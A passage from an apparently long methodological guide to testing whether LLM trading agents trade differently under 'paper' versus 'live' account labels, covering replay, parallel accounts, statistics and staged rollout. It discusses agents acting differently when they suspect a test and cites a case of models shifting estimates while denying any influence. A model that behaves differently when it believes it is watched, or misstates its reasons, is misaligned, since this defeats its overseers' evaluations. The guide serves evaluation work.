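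Järviniemi and colleagues built such checks into *Propensity Inference*, their study of misconduct in office scenarios. Besides features that might matter, they randomised the scenario's date and the names of the tags around the model's reasoning. They also describe how adjusting a test until it produces an effect can mislead. Suppose a team tries twenty wordings of "live", keeps the one followed by the smallest trades, and then compares it with "paper". Part of the gap will be due to luck, because the team picked the wording for its extreme result. The team should choose wordings before seeing the trades, or repeat the comparison on new situations.

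### What to measure

A label could change one part of a trade and leave the rest alone, so the team should record several decisions from each response.

| Decision | What to record |
|---|---|
| Trade or no trade | Whether the agent places an order |
| Direction | The asset, and whether the position is long or short |
| Size | The position's value as a share of the balance, counting no trade as zero |
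| Leverage | The leverage requested, if the agent trades |
| Stop orders | Whether the agent sets one, and how far from the current price |
| Research | Which tools the agent uses before deciding, and how often |
| Obedience to limits | Whether the order breaks a rule in the owner's instructions |

The average trade size needs to include skipped trades as zeros, because an agent that skips its weaker ideas with real money may make larger trades on average when it does trade, yet take less risk overall.

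The team should record whether the agent obeys its limits, because often only the model enforces them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined the released code of seven academic trading designs. None enforced stop-losses, caps on exposure or cooling-off periods outside the language model. To measure obedience, the team should record the order the agent requested, even if the harness would have rejected it.

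The team should take all these figures from the tool calls rather than from the agent's own account. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed trades in Chinese shares by matching 13 models' reports with their order requests, the responses and the resulting balances. Of 1,070 trading points, 73% had at least one gap, most often a lack of evidence for the decision. An agent's stated reasons are also weak evidence about the label's effect, because an agent could write that it treats paper and real money alike and still trade differently. In the betting task of Betley and colleagues, Claude models repeatedly revised their estimates until the estimates favoured the good cause, while insisting in their reasoning that the bet had no influence.

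Profit is a much poorer measure than any of these. Suppose an agent buys $5,000 of Ether under one label and $2,000 under another. If the price rises by 1%, it gains $50 and $20, and if the price falls by 1%, it loses the same amounts. Over equal numbers of these rises and falls, the average profit is zero under both labels, although the agent risked two and a half times as much under one. After retracting three of their own findings, Barton and colleagues now prefer to measure what agents choose. They note that such measures contain no market variance and can be taken within a day, while trading results take weeks.

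### The replay of 416 situations

The closest existing method comes from DX Research Group, the laboratory behind DXAP. In June 2026, it replayed 416 situations that it had captured on seven days of real operation, changing the model but keeping the situation fixed. A label test would keep the model fixed too and change only the account label.

The replay scored each decision by regret, which is how far the result fell short of the best one achievable in that situation, and limited the influence of extreme values. The three models averaged between 263.27 and 264.37 basis points of regret. Chance could easily produce differences this small, so the replay did not show that any model traded better or worse than the others.

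The models differed in how often they gave the same answer to the same input. In 280 further cases, the laboratory removed the option of staying out of the market and ran each input three times at a temperature of 0.6, which allows some randomness in the answers. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90 to 95%. These changes did not measurably worsen results, since all three models' choices were about as good as random picks. Removing the option to wait may also have exaggerated the variation, because agents had to choose a trade even without a strong preference.

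This variation could easily look like a label effect. Suppose a tester runs each situation once under "paper" and once under "live", and counts how often the trades differ. If the label has no influence and the agent chooses action k with probability pₖ, the chance that the two trades differ is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

and the chance that three trades are not all the same is

1 − (p₁³ + p₂³ + p₃³ + …)

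If Claude Fable 5 always chose between just two actions, its 35% rate of change over three runs implies that two runs would differ about 23% of the time. If a model picks among four actions with equal probability, its choice changes 94% of the time over three runs, which is close to the rate for the Qwen models, and 75% of the time over two. A tester who ran such a model once under each label could therefore see different trades in three quarters of situations even if the label had no effect.

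Repeated runs and a null arm show how much variation to expect. If two groups with identical inputs differ as much as "paper" and "live" do, the test has not found a label effect. Barton and colleagues got profit figures about $3,500 apart from byte-identical prompt templates. Setting the same random seed in the simulator doesn't solve the problem because, as *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) points out, the seed may fix the starting conditions and the order of play without fixing the text the model generates.

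The amount of random variation also depends on the measure. *From language-model stock rankings to testable economic rules* (2026) ran a model called Luna five times on identical monthly data for 50 Shanghai shares. The selections from any two runs overlapped by 83% on average, but they matched exactly in only 132 of 720 comparisons. A label test that counted any change in the selection would therefore be very noisy, though measuring the proportion of money in risky assets might be much less so.

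Replay is cheap compared with other trading experiments. Replaying the 416 situations cost $8.25 in model fees for Qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 for Claude Fable 5, or about two cents and 49 cents per situation. At those prices, 100 responses to each of 100 situations would cost roughly $200 with Qwen3.7-plus and $4,900 with Claude Fable 5. The number of situations a test needs depends on how small an effect the owner wants to detect.

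### One situation, with invented responses

An agent has $10,000 in cash and no position. Ether has risen 3% in four hours. The agent's owner has told it to trade with the trend when it looks strong and never to put more than 60% of the balance into one position. The team collects ten responses under each label, five with each wording, and repeats the "paper" group as a null arm. Every trade is a long position in Ether within the 60% limit.

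| Label | Trades in ten responses | Average position when trading | Average position over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 8 | 50% | 40% |
| Paper (null arm) | 7 | 49% | 34% |
| Live | 5 | 56% | 28% |
| Account B | 7 | 51% | 36% |
| No mention | 8 | 48% | 38% |

The agent seems more careful under the "live" label. In the main group, its average position was 12 percentage points smaller than under "paper". A team that looked only at completed trades would have reached the opposite conclusion, because the live trades were larger on average.

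But the two groups with identical "paper" inputs also differ, by six points. The number of trades is no more convincing. Thirteen of the 20 responses in the main "paper" and "live" groups are trades, split eight to five. A random split of those 13 trades would be at least that uneven about 35% of the time.

The wording makes the result even less certain. The average position is 54% under "This is a paper trading account" and 26% under "Orders on this account go to a simulator". The matching "live" wordings give 34% and 22%, so the label appears to change the position by 20 points with the first pair and four with the second. With five responses per wording, the difference between the pairs could be chance, or the agent could be reacting to the phrase "paper trading".

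Testing more situations would help to decide. Suppose the agent's average position in a quiet market is 6% under "paper" and 3% under "live". In a third situation, where it already holds a large position, it keeps 80% under both. The three differences are −12, −3 and 0 points, so D is −5 points. Three situations are far too few for a conclusion, but consistently smaller positions under "live" across many situations, by much more than the gap in the null arm, would be good evidence that the label makes this agent more careful.

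### What a single turn leaves out

Replay shows what an agent does next from a recorded history. It can't show how small differences in behavior add up, because the history reflects what the agent did under the original label. For example, an agent that trades slightly less on a live account will have a different balance and different notes after a week.

The model must at least make new decisions under the changed label. *CEO Arena* (2026), a test of models as company managers, notes that replaying old decisions under new conditions shows how those decisions would turn out but not how the agents would adapt. In a label test, the model responds to the new label, but only for one turn. Barton and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own replay and draw no conclusions from it about live profit.

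### Parallel accounts in four cells

A team can run separate accounts side by side for several weeks to see how consequences build up. Each account starts with the same balance, model and instructions, and the team randomly assigns it to one of the four combinations of label and execution used in the earlier formula for the execution and behavioural gaps.

| | Paper execution | Live execution |
|---|---|---|
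| Label "paper" | True label. This is the ordinary paper trial and the starting point for the comparisons. | False label. Minus the cell to the left, it gives the execution gap for an agent told "paper". |
| Label "live" | False label. Minus the cell above, it gives the behavioural gap in the simulator. | True label. Minus the cell above, it gives the behavioural gap in the real market. Minus the cell to the left, it gives the execution gap for an agent told "live". |

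Medical researchers use the same arrangement, called the balanced placebo design, to separate the effect of a drug from the effect of expecting it. Some people receive the drug and others a placebo, and half of each group are misinformed about which they got. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* reports that for remifentanil, an opioid painkiller, the effects of drug and expectation on pain added up. In a study of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, expectations affected pain only when people had received the drug. The effect of an account label could likewise depend on whether the fills are real.

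*Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* describes a half version of the design, in which everyone receives a placebo and only the information varies. The trading equivalent uses only the two cells with paper execution. It risks no money and still measures how the label's effect builds up over time, but only under the simulator's fills.

Every account should start at the same time and take its turns on the same schedule, since a fifteen-minute offset produced quite different results on DXAP. The team needs several accounts per cell, because each account's later trades depend on its earlier ones and so don't count as independent results. For each order, the team should save both the intended trade and the actual fill, as *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* did. In that trial, methods with larger execution discrepancies did not necessarily show larger gaps between historical simulation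 and paper trading, so returns are a poor guide to execution quality.

In the cell where the agent trades real money under a "paper" label, small balances and a hard leverage cap in the harness would limit the owner's losses, although a cap can also hide reckless behaviour. A team that leaves this cell out can still split the total difference into the label's effect with simulated fills and the effect of real fills under a "real" label, but can't tell whether the label matters more when the fills are real.

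### If the agent doubts the label

If changing the account label to "live" has no effect, the agent may treat real and simulated money alike, or it may not have believed the label. The team should therefore check what the agent believed, but only after it has made its decision, because asking people about their beliefs can change how they respond. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* describes a learning experiment in which people who rated their expectations as they went along were slower to adjust their bodily responses when warning signals changed meaning.

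Once the order is complete, the team can copy the session, ask the agent in the copy how likely it is, from 0 to 100%, that orders on this account reach a real exchange, and then discard the copy. A yes-or-no question would be too crude, since the models in the cybersecurity exercises described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* often called the same services real in one place and simulated in another. The question itself can make the agent doubt the label, so the team should ask it in the same words under every label and compare the answers.

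Testers should also use more than one method to check whether the agent believes the label. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, prompted models in several ways to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. It separated clues in the task from clues in the environment, such as tool responses. In a trading test, this separation would help show whether the agent doubts the label or has noticed something odd in the price data. The agent's written reasoning can also provide evidence. *Trilemma* classified reasoning sentence by sentence, separating remarks about a simulated clock from suspicions that the situation was a constructed test. It counted a hedged remark if the agent took the possibility seriously.

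Suppose the average stated chance that orders are real is 20% under "paper" and 60% under "live", and the agent's average position is 12 percentage points smaller under "live". If the label works only through this belief, and in proportion to it, going from certainty that the orders are simulated to certainty that they are real would reduce the position by

12/(0.60 − 0.20) = 30 percentage points

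Both assumptions are strong, so this figure should accompany the plain 12-point difference, not replace it. Throwing out the responses in which the agent doubted the label would be worse, because doubt might be more common in quiet markets or in more cautious runs, and the remaining "live" and "paper" groups would then no longer be comparable.

### If the word "paper" suggests an exercise

A model's training data probably includes many tutorials and trading games that use the phrase "paper trading". The word "paper" may therefore prompt textbook behaviour even if the model's reasoning doesn't take into account whether anyone can lose money. A label such as "Orders on this account go to a simulator" gives the same information without the phrase. If the agent changes its trades only when the label includes "paper", the word's associations are probably the cause. If it changes them just as much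 under the plain description, the cause is more likely to be the information that the orders are simulated. The meaningless label tests whether the agent reacts to having any label at all.

The reason for the label's effect may not matter much to an owner. If the broker's software puts the word "paper" into every input during the trial and removes it afterwards, the owner needs to know what effect that word has on the agent. The team should therefore include the exact text from the owner's harness among the wordings it tests.

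### False labels and truthful ones

In replay, the label "live" is false because no orders are sent. Two of the four cells in the parallel trial also need false labels. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, make the same point about the balanced placebo design. They contrast it with an ordinary double-blind trial, in which researchers truthfully tell participants that they will receive either a drug or a placebo, without saying which. Miller and colleagues object to deception mainly because it takes away people's right to decide with full information whether to take part. Whether anything similar applies to a language model is an open question, but it certainly applies to account owners, who should agree before anyone trades their money under a false label.

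Miller and colleagues also worry that patients who discover a deception may doubt what doctors tell them later. Models may similarly learn to treat account labels as unreliable if developers routinely use false ones and records of the tests end up in training data. An agent that treats a "live" label as probably false would be a poor subject for further tests and might trade dangerously with real money.

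Miller and colleagues' compromise is authorised deception, in which researchers warn participants beforehand that some of the information will be misleading. A team could add a notice to the agent's instructions saying that some account descriptions may be inaccurate. The notice might make the agent ignore every label. However, in one experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, students who had heard that psychologists occasionally use deception reacted to a false threat of electric shocks just like students who had not. Their warning was much vaguer, though, and models may respond differently. The team could include the notice in a random half of the runs and see whether it changes the label's effect.

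The team can avoid false labels by randomising the account itself. At randomly chosen moments, it opens a batch of new accounts with $1,000 each and tosses a coin to decide which hold real money and which are simulated. Each agent reads a true label, and the rest of its input is identical. The agent chooses its first order before anything has filled, so any systematic difference between first orders on paper and live accounts comes from behaviour, not execution. Later orders can reflect both, so the team can close the accounts and start again.

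This design costs real money and tests fewer situations, because a new account has no losing position to hold or abandon, and few teams would fund enough accounts to test how an agent behaves with $1 million. The team could also truthfully tell every agent that its account was randomly assigned to be paper or live and that it won't be told which. This resembles a double-blind trial and helps isolate the execution gap until the agent can tell from its fills which kind of account it has.

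Replay with false labels and new accounts with true labels have different weaknesses, so a team that has the resources should run both tests on the same agent. The replayed situations should have no open positions and the same balance as the new accounts. If the agent takes smaller positions under "live" than under "paper" in replay but not on the new accounts, it may be reacting to something about the replay, such as an old date, that makes the label less believable or changes what it means.

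## How much data a test needs and what can mislead it

A test of an account label needs enough data to distinguish the label's effect from the differences that arise even between identical agents. The amount depends mostly on what the team measures.

### Why profit is a poor yardstick

Suppose an owner runs two simulated accounts, labels one "paper" and the other "live", and compares their average daily returns. The label truly changes the return by 5 basis points a day. On a $10,000 account this is $5 a day, or about 18% of the account over a year. Each account's daily return has a standard deviation, the typical size of its swings, of 200 basis points. With these illustrative inputs, each account needs

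n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(200/5)² ≈ 25,000 days

The ratio 200/5 means that the daily noise is forty times as large as the effect. It is squared because chance error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the number of days. The 2 is there because both accounts contribute noise. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a label with no effect would still appear to have an effect in 5% of tests. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For a market that trades every day, 25,000 days is almost 69 years.

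The test can need far fewer days if both accounts trade on the same days, because the market moves both and a day-by-day comparison removes that shared movement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same kind of pairing for two models that answer the same questions. If the two accounts' returns have a correlation of r, the number of days needed is multiplied by 1 − r. At a correlation of 0.95, about 1,250 days are enough, or nearly three and a half years, but the agents must hold nearly the same positions to reach that correlation. At 0.5, the test would still take 12,500 days.

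Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade on recorded US stock prices from three periods, each lasting most of a year. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A paper account and a live one that finish a year five points apart may therefore differ only by luck.

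Even showing that one strategy makes money can take a decade. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) uses the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return divided by the variability of its returns. The number of standard errors by which the average return exceeds zero is roughly the yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 therefore needs about eleven years to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

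Wang learned more from the agents' holdings than from their returns. A prompt rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain or risk-averse markets cut the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's portfolio in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs. If the rule had no effect, all six pairs would move in the same direction about 3% of the time.

### Counting decisions instead

In paired replay, the agent faces each situation twice, once labeled "paper" and once labeled "live", and makes a choice each time, such as whether to trade. Suppose it trades only under "paper" in 20% of pairs and only under "live" in 15%. Its choices then differ in 35% of pairs, while its overall trading rate is 5 percentage points higher under "paper".

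McNemar's test looks only at the pairs that disagree. If the label had no effect, these would split about evenly between the two directions. Let d be the share of pairs that disagree and δ the true difference. A formula that *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* credits to Connor (1987) gives the number of pairs needed:

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]²/δ²

With d = 0.35 and δ = 0.05, n is about 1,100 pairs. Of these, 220 would be expected to have a trade only under "paper" and 165 only under "live". The gap of 55 is 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) times its standard error of about 20. At the replay prices given earlier, the 2,200 responses would cost about $44 with Qwen3.7-plus and $1,080 with Claude Fable 5.

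How much data a test needs depends on how often the agent reaches different decisions from the same information. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), two runs of the same model on identical financial data reached different conclusions 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model. If an agent chose between two options almost at random, two runs would differ about half the time.

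| Pairs that disagree | Pairs needed to detect 5 points | Pairs needed to detect 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 370 | 1,500 |
| 35% | 1,100 | 4,400 |
| 50% | 1,600 | 6,300 |

A team could also run each situation several times under each label. On coding problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval around the median model's score by only about 14%, because models usually pass or fail the same problem every time. Repeats should help a label test more than that, since pairing removes the stable differences between situations. But repeats don't add new kinds of market to the sample, so 1,100 different situations are better than 110 run ten times each.

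Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to reduce the noise. An agent that trades 51% of the time under one label and 49% under the other might then always trade under the first and never under the second. An agent that trades 90% and 60% of the time might always trade under both, which would hide a large effect. Temperature zero also may not remove the noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that scores from single runs ranged over 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and that this variation persisted at temperature zero.

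### Situations from the same day

The figure of 1,100 depends on every pair adding independent information. Twenty situations from the day of a crash are closer to repeated observations of one event. If the label makes the agent cautious only in crashes, all twenty pairs may show an effect that would be absent on most other days.

Clustering by day allows for this by treating the day as the unit of evidence. If each day supplies m pairs, and ρ is the correlation between the label's effects in two pairs from the same day, the number of pairs grows by the factor

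1 + (m − 1)ρ

With an illustrative correlation of 0.1, the requirement of 1,100 independent pairs becomes:

| Pairs per day | Factor | Pairs needed | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1,540 | 308 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 3,190 | 160 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 11,990 | 120 |

Taking more situations from the same days soon stops helping. At this correlation, the test needs more than 110 days, no matter how many pairs come from each day. The days can come from stored records, so the team doesn't have to wait, but a week of records is weak evidence for a general claim. DX Research Group's replay of 416 situations drew on only seven days.

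Barton and colleagues found that intervals based on single positions were about 2.5 times too narrow, because positions opened on the same day share the same price movements. A correct interval that narrow would have required about six times as much data (2.5²). The same factor would raise 1,100 pairs to almost 6,900. Replay probably needs a smaller increase, because both labels face the same prices and the team compares choices instead of profits. If the label has no effect in any situation, the random choices of separate sessions should be independent even on the same day.

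Parallel accounts are not independent either. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 200 paper accounts run for seven trading days. All fifty agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 bought the same semiconductor stock, and five that could not communicate bought it at the same price in the same second. If such agents held half as much of that stock under a "live" label, one bad week for chipmakers would make the label appear to improve returns in every account.

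### What identical agents produce

Profits in Barton and colleagues' null arm differed by about $3,500, so a $2,000 gap between "paper" and "live" agents in that test would not have been evidence of a label effect.

Timing alone can also separate identical agents. The three pairs on schedules fifteen minutes apart finished $109, $55 and $84 apart. Three pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, but they put the typical difference at about $86. At that level of noise, detecting an average gap of $50 would take

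2.8² × (86/50)² ≈ 23 pairs of accounts

A null arm can also check whether the team's intervals are wide enough. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had 40 versions of two models answer the same questions twice. The true difference between two samples from the same version is zero, and a 95% interval should miss the true value 5% of the time, so about two of the 40 intervals should have excluded zero. On questions about self-interest, two did. If ten had, the intervals would have been too narrow. Kaplan also found that readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about three percentage points between servers. A team that ran "paper" on one server and "live" on another could mistake such a difference for an effect of the label.

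### Early looks, many outcomes and chosen winners

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the label has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. But checking every day and stopping at the first value below 0.05 raises the risk of a false alarm, from 5% to about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks. One of Barton and colleagues' p-values went from 0.0067 to 0.19 to 0.0277 as data arrived, so whether a team announced an effect would have depended on when it stopped.

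The simplest remedy is to fix the amount of data beforehand and test once. A team that wants to stop early can use a rule designed for checking the results repeatedly. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software with such a rule, which ended two validation runs after 521 and 608 of 1,500 trials.

Testing many outcomes raises the same problem. If the label affected none of the seven decisions listed earlier and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Holm's procedure corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such a correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer to leave out. Barton and colleagues warn that one success among 35 overlapping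 definitions is consistent with chance. When there is no real effect, a 95% interval lies wholly above zero 2.5% of the time, so 35 attempts produce about one such interval on average.

Choosing the best performer on paper can create a gap between paper and live results even if the agent behaves the same way in both. Gencay had GPT-4.1 design 100 trading strategies and picked the one that performed best on prices from 2017 to 2021. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69 in that period and 0.18 from 2022 to 2025. Both periods were simulated, so neither real money nor real fills caused the fall, though an owner who had gone live in 2022 might have blamed one of them. It is fairer to compare a live account with a new paper run over the same dates than with the record that led the owner to choose the agent.

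Registering the test plan in advance limits most of these errors. The team should specify the main outcome, the label wordings, the number of pairs and days, the rules for leaving out data, and how to treat positions still open at the end. Open positions matter because if the "live" label makes an agent hold longer, a count of closed positions will miss more of the trades it makes under that label.

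Pilot results can help a team plan a test but should not count as part of its evidence, because an effect chosen because it was large tends to shrink when measured again. Kaplan's preliminary run showed a shift of about 18 percentage points on questions about self-interest, and a new set of questions showed a shift of 12.

A team that only wants to know whether the "live" label lowers the trading rate can use a one-sided test, which needs about 860 pairs instead of 1,100. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* notes that researchers must make this choice in advance. The team could not then use the test to claim that the label made the agent trade more.

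### How to support a claim of no gap

A non-significant result may mean only that the test was too small. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that no statistical test can show an effect to be exactly zero, but a test can rule out effects large enough to matter. The team sets the largest difference it would accept in either direction, then runs two one-sided tests, one against the upper limit and one against the lower, each at the 5% level. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference, which leaves 5% on each side, lies entirely within the limits.

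For example, an owner might decide that a change of up to three percentage points in average position size is harmless. On a $10,000 account, this is $300 of extra position, which would lose $30 if the price fell by 10%. Four invented tests of the "live" label show the possible outcomes, in percentage points:

| Estimated effect | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
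| −0.8 | 1.1 | −2.6 to +1.0 | −3.0 to +1.4 | No gap large enough to matter |
| −0.8 | 2.0 | −4.1 to +2.5 | −4.7 to +3.1 | Undecided |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.3 to −0.7 | −2.5 to −0.5 | A gap, but too small to matter |
| −4.0 | 1.0 | −5.6 to −2.4 | −6.0 to −2.0 | A gap that may matter |

Both tests with an estimate of −0.8 are non-significant because their 95% intervals include zero. Only the more precise one supports a claim of no meaningful gap, since the other is also compatible with a reduction of four points.

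The owner has to set the limits before seeing the result, or they will be tempted to widen them until the interval fits. Leverage needs its own limit. An owner who considers half a step on DXAP's risk setting negligible could use ±0.2.

Equivalence tests need somewhat more data than ordinary ones. If 35% of pairs disagree and the label truly has no effect, showing that the trading rate changes by less than five percentage points takes about 1,200 pairs, before any allowance for clustering. If the true difference is two points, it is only three points from the five-point limit, and the test needs about 2,400 pairs.

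Fayaz and colleagues tested whether reading another agent's new post made an agent more likely to place the same trade that morning. They estimated an effect of +2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to +9.3. They reported this null result usefully, concluding only that an effect above about nine points was unlikely. Pairs of agents placed a matching trade on 21% of mornings, so even an effect of eight points, which the data did not rule out, would have been substantial.

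Wang's claim that agents "earned as much without their headlines" is too strong. Removing the news changed returns by an average of −0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to +2.7. An owner who cares about a two-point difference can't rule one out from this result.

### When a result expires

The result of a label test applies to one model in one harness. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

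Changing a model's settings can affect its behavior as much as switching to a new model. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. The two gave acceptable answers to questions about self-interest almost equally often when step-by-step reasoning was on, but with reasoning off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice did so 30 percentage points less often. An owner who shortens an agent's reasoning to save money should therefore repeat the label test.

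After changing the harness, the team should rebuild the inputs with the new software, because the saved inputs still contain the old prompts and data display. A quick check with 100 pairs would cost only a few dollars with a cheap model, but if 35% of the pairs disagreed, it could reliably detect only label effects of about 17 percentage points or more.

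## Ways to narrow the gap before and after going live

Most of what simulators leave out is easy to add. A team that trades on Hyperliquid can copy the exchange's margin tables into its paper engine, so that it liquidates positions at the exchange's thresholds, and can charge the actual funding rate every hour. The engine should fill a buy order at the prices sellers are asking, not at the mark price, and only up to the quantity on offer. These changes take programming time, but they reduce the execution gap without putting money at risk.

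### Calibrating the simulator on small live orders

Only real orders show the errors that remain. The team can send a small order to the exchange and a copy to the paper engine at the same moment, then record the difference between the two prices. If these differences have a standard deviation of 10 basis points, estimating their average to within 1 basis point either way, with 95% confidence, takes

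(1.96 × 10/1)² ≈ 384 orders

At $50 an order and an assumed 10 basis points in fees and slippage, each order costs five cents. The whole exercise costs about $19, not counting gains or losses on the positions. The team should spread the orders over several weeks, because an engine tuned in a calm week could simulate fills that are far too favorable in a crash. It should adjust the engine using the earlier orders and check it against the later ones.

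A simulator needs to match which orders the exchange rejects, as well as how many. Suppose an agent places 100 orders, of which 50 would gain $10 each and 50 would lose $6 each, for a total profit of $200. The live market rejects 20% of the winning orders, because other traders want the same contracts, and 5% of the losing ones. The profit then averages 40 × $10 − 47.5 × $6 = $115. A simulator that rejects the same number of orders at random shows an average profit of $175. To reject orders more as the live market does, the simulator can hold each paper order for as long as a live order takes to arrive, then fill it only if the offer is still there.

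Calibration can also narrow the behavioural gap a little, because an account that pays funding and has orders rejected gives the agent fewer clues that the account is simulated. But the calibration is valid only for orders of about the size the team tested, and the team has to repeat it when the exchange changes its rules or the market becomes less liquid.

### Giving the agent the same input in both modes

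The team can keep an account label from changing the agent's decisions by making the paper and live inputs identical. The agent calls the same order tool in both modes, and a setting the model can't see determines whether the order goes to the simulator or the exchange. Zhang and colleagues report that the models in *Prediction Arena* could reach the exchanges only through the harness's tools, and a harness of that kind could easily hide the routing.

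Matching the smaller details takes more work. The paper account should start with the amount the owner plans to put in, say $1,012.37, instead of a round $10,000. When the simulator refuses an order, it should return the exchange's error message in the same format. Order numbers and response times should look alike in both accounts, and both should start from the same stored notes. A program can then compare the two inputs on the first turn character by character, and if they match, the behavioural gap on that turn is zero.

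Giving the agent the same inputs in the paper trial and in live trading makes the trial a better predictor, but it doesn't make the agent trade well. If neutral wording leads the agent to assume the money is simulated and therefore take more risk, it will take the same risk with real money.

Hiding the mode from the agent can also hide it from people. Someone who changes the routing setting by mistake could send a test agent's orders to the exchange. The operator's screen and logs should show the mode clearly, and a paper deployment should not have the password or key for the live account.

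A capable agent may still work out from its fills whether it is in paper or live mode. The label test can check whether this matters. If the agent makes the same trades whether its input says "paper" or "live", a guess based on fills probably won't change them, although the agent might give more weight to its own inference than to a label. The team can also measure how much the fills reveal about the mode by showing a model 200 trading histories from the same dates, half paper and half live, and asking which are which. Random guessing would get 50% right, give or take seven points. A score of 70% would mean the histories contain clues, and the model's explanations might help the team find them.

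### Starting small, beside two paper twins

The live account should start with little money, because the earlier checks will have missed some differences. A team might begin with $500, move to $2,000 and then to $10,000, and spend at least a month at each stage. The team also runs a paper account with the same model, instructions and starting balance, and both accounts receive the same market data at the same time, so a change in the market can't explain a difference between them.

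One twin is not enough, because identical agents often make different choices. A second twin shows how far apart two accounts drift by chance.

Let L be the live account's position as a percentage of its balance, with short positions counted as negative, and let A and B be the positions of the two twins. The excess divergence is

G = ½(|L − A| + |L − B|) − |A − B|

The first part is the average distance between the live account and the twins. Subtracting the distance between the twins removes the distance due to chance, so G averages zero if all three accounts behave alike. For an agent that trades several assets, the team calculates G for each asset and adds the results.

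In this invented example, the team checks the positions at noon each day. All figures are percentages of the balance or percentage points.

| Day | Live (L) | Twin A | Twin B | Average distance from live to twins | Distance between twins | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 | 45 | 35 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 10 | +15 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | +30 |
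| Thursday | −10 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| Friday | 10 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 10 | +15 |
| Average | 12 | 37 | 35 | 25 | 10 | +15 |

The team needs to set a stopping threshold before it goes live. To estimate how often a threshold would raise a false alarm, it can run groups of three paper accounts and treat one account in each group as if it were live. Twenty groups over ten weeks give 200 weekly averages of G. If only two of them exceed 12 points, a threshold of 12 would raise a false alarm in about 1% of weeks, which gives an 11% chance of at least one false alarm over twelve weeks. These rates are rough because groups that trade in the same week share the same market.

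The example's average of 15 is above the threshold, so the harness blocks new positions but still lets the agent close old ones, and the team looks for the cause. Suppose the log shows that the exchange rejected an order on Tuesday morning. The team gives the live account's next input to the paper agent twenty times. If the paper agent also takes small positions, something in that input is responsible, probably the rejection, and the simulator should reject such orders too. If it takes large positions, the team should look for differences outside the saved text, such as a different model version.

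G can miss some changes. If each twin is randomly either 50% long or 50% short and the live account never trades, the live account is always 50 points from both twins. The twins are either zero or 100 points apart, for an average of 50, so G averages zero. The team should therefore also compare average position size, ignoring direction. It also needs a loss limit, such as stopping when the live account has fallen by 10%, because the agents could trade equally recklessly in all three accounts.

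Twins incur model fees but no trading losses. At the replay prices given earlier, two twins that each take a turn every fifteen minutes would cost about $4 a day with Qwen3.7-plus and $94 a day with Claude Fable 5. Within a week, the Claude Fable 5 pair would cost more than a $500 account holds.

### From a small live account to a large one

A month of good agreement at $500 provides little evidence about market impact. By a common rule of thumb, an order's price impact rises with the square root of its size. If a $5,000 order moves the price by 1 basis point and costs the trader 50 cents, a $500,000 order in the same market would move the price by 10 basis points and cost $500, which is 1,000 times as much for an order 100 times as large. The $50 calibration orders would move the price by a tenth of a basis point, which is far too little to measure.

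The agent may also decide differently with a larger balance, since several models became more cautious as the sums in a gamble grew. To check this before each increase, the team can run another paper account with the next stage's balance. If that account takes smaller positions relative to its balance, the size of the sum is probably the reason, because the money is still simulated. The paper account can't show the extra market impact of larger orders, so the team should raise the live balance in moderate steps and measure slippage after each one.

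A company that gives the same agent to many customers needs to add up their orders, since the accounts may all buy the same asset at once.

### Limits where orders are sent

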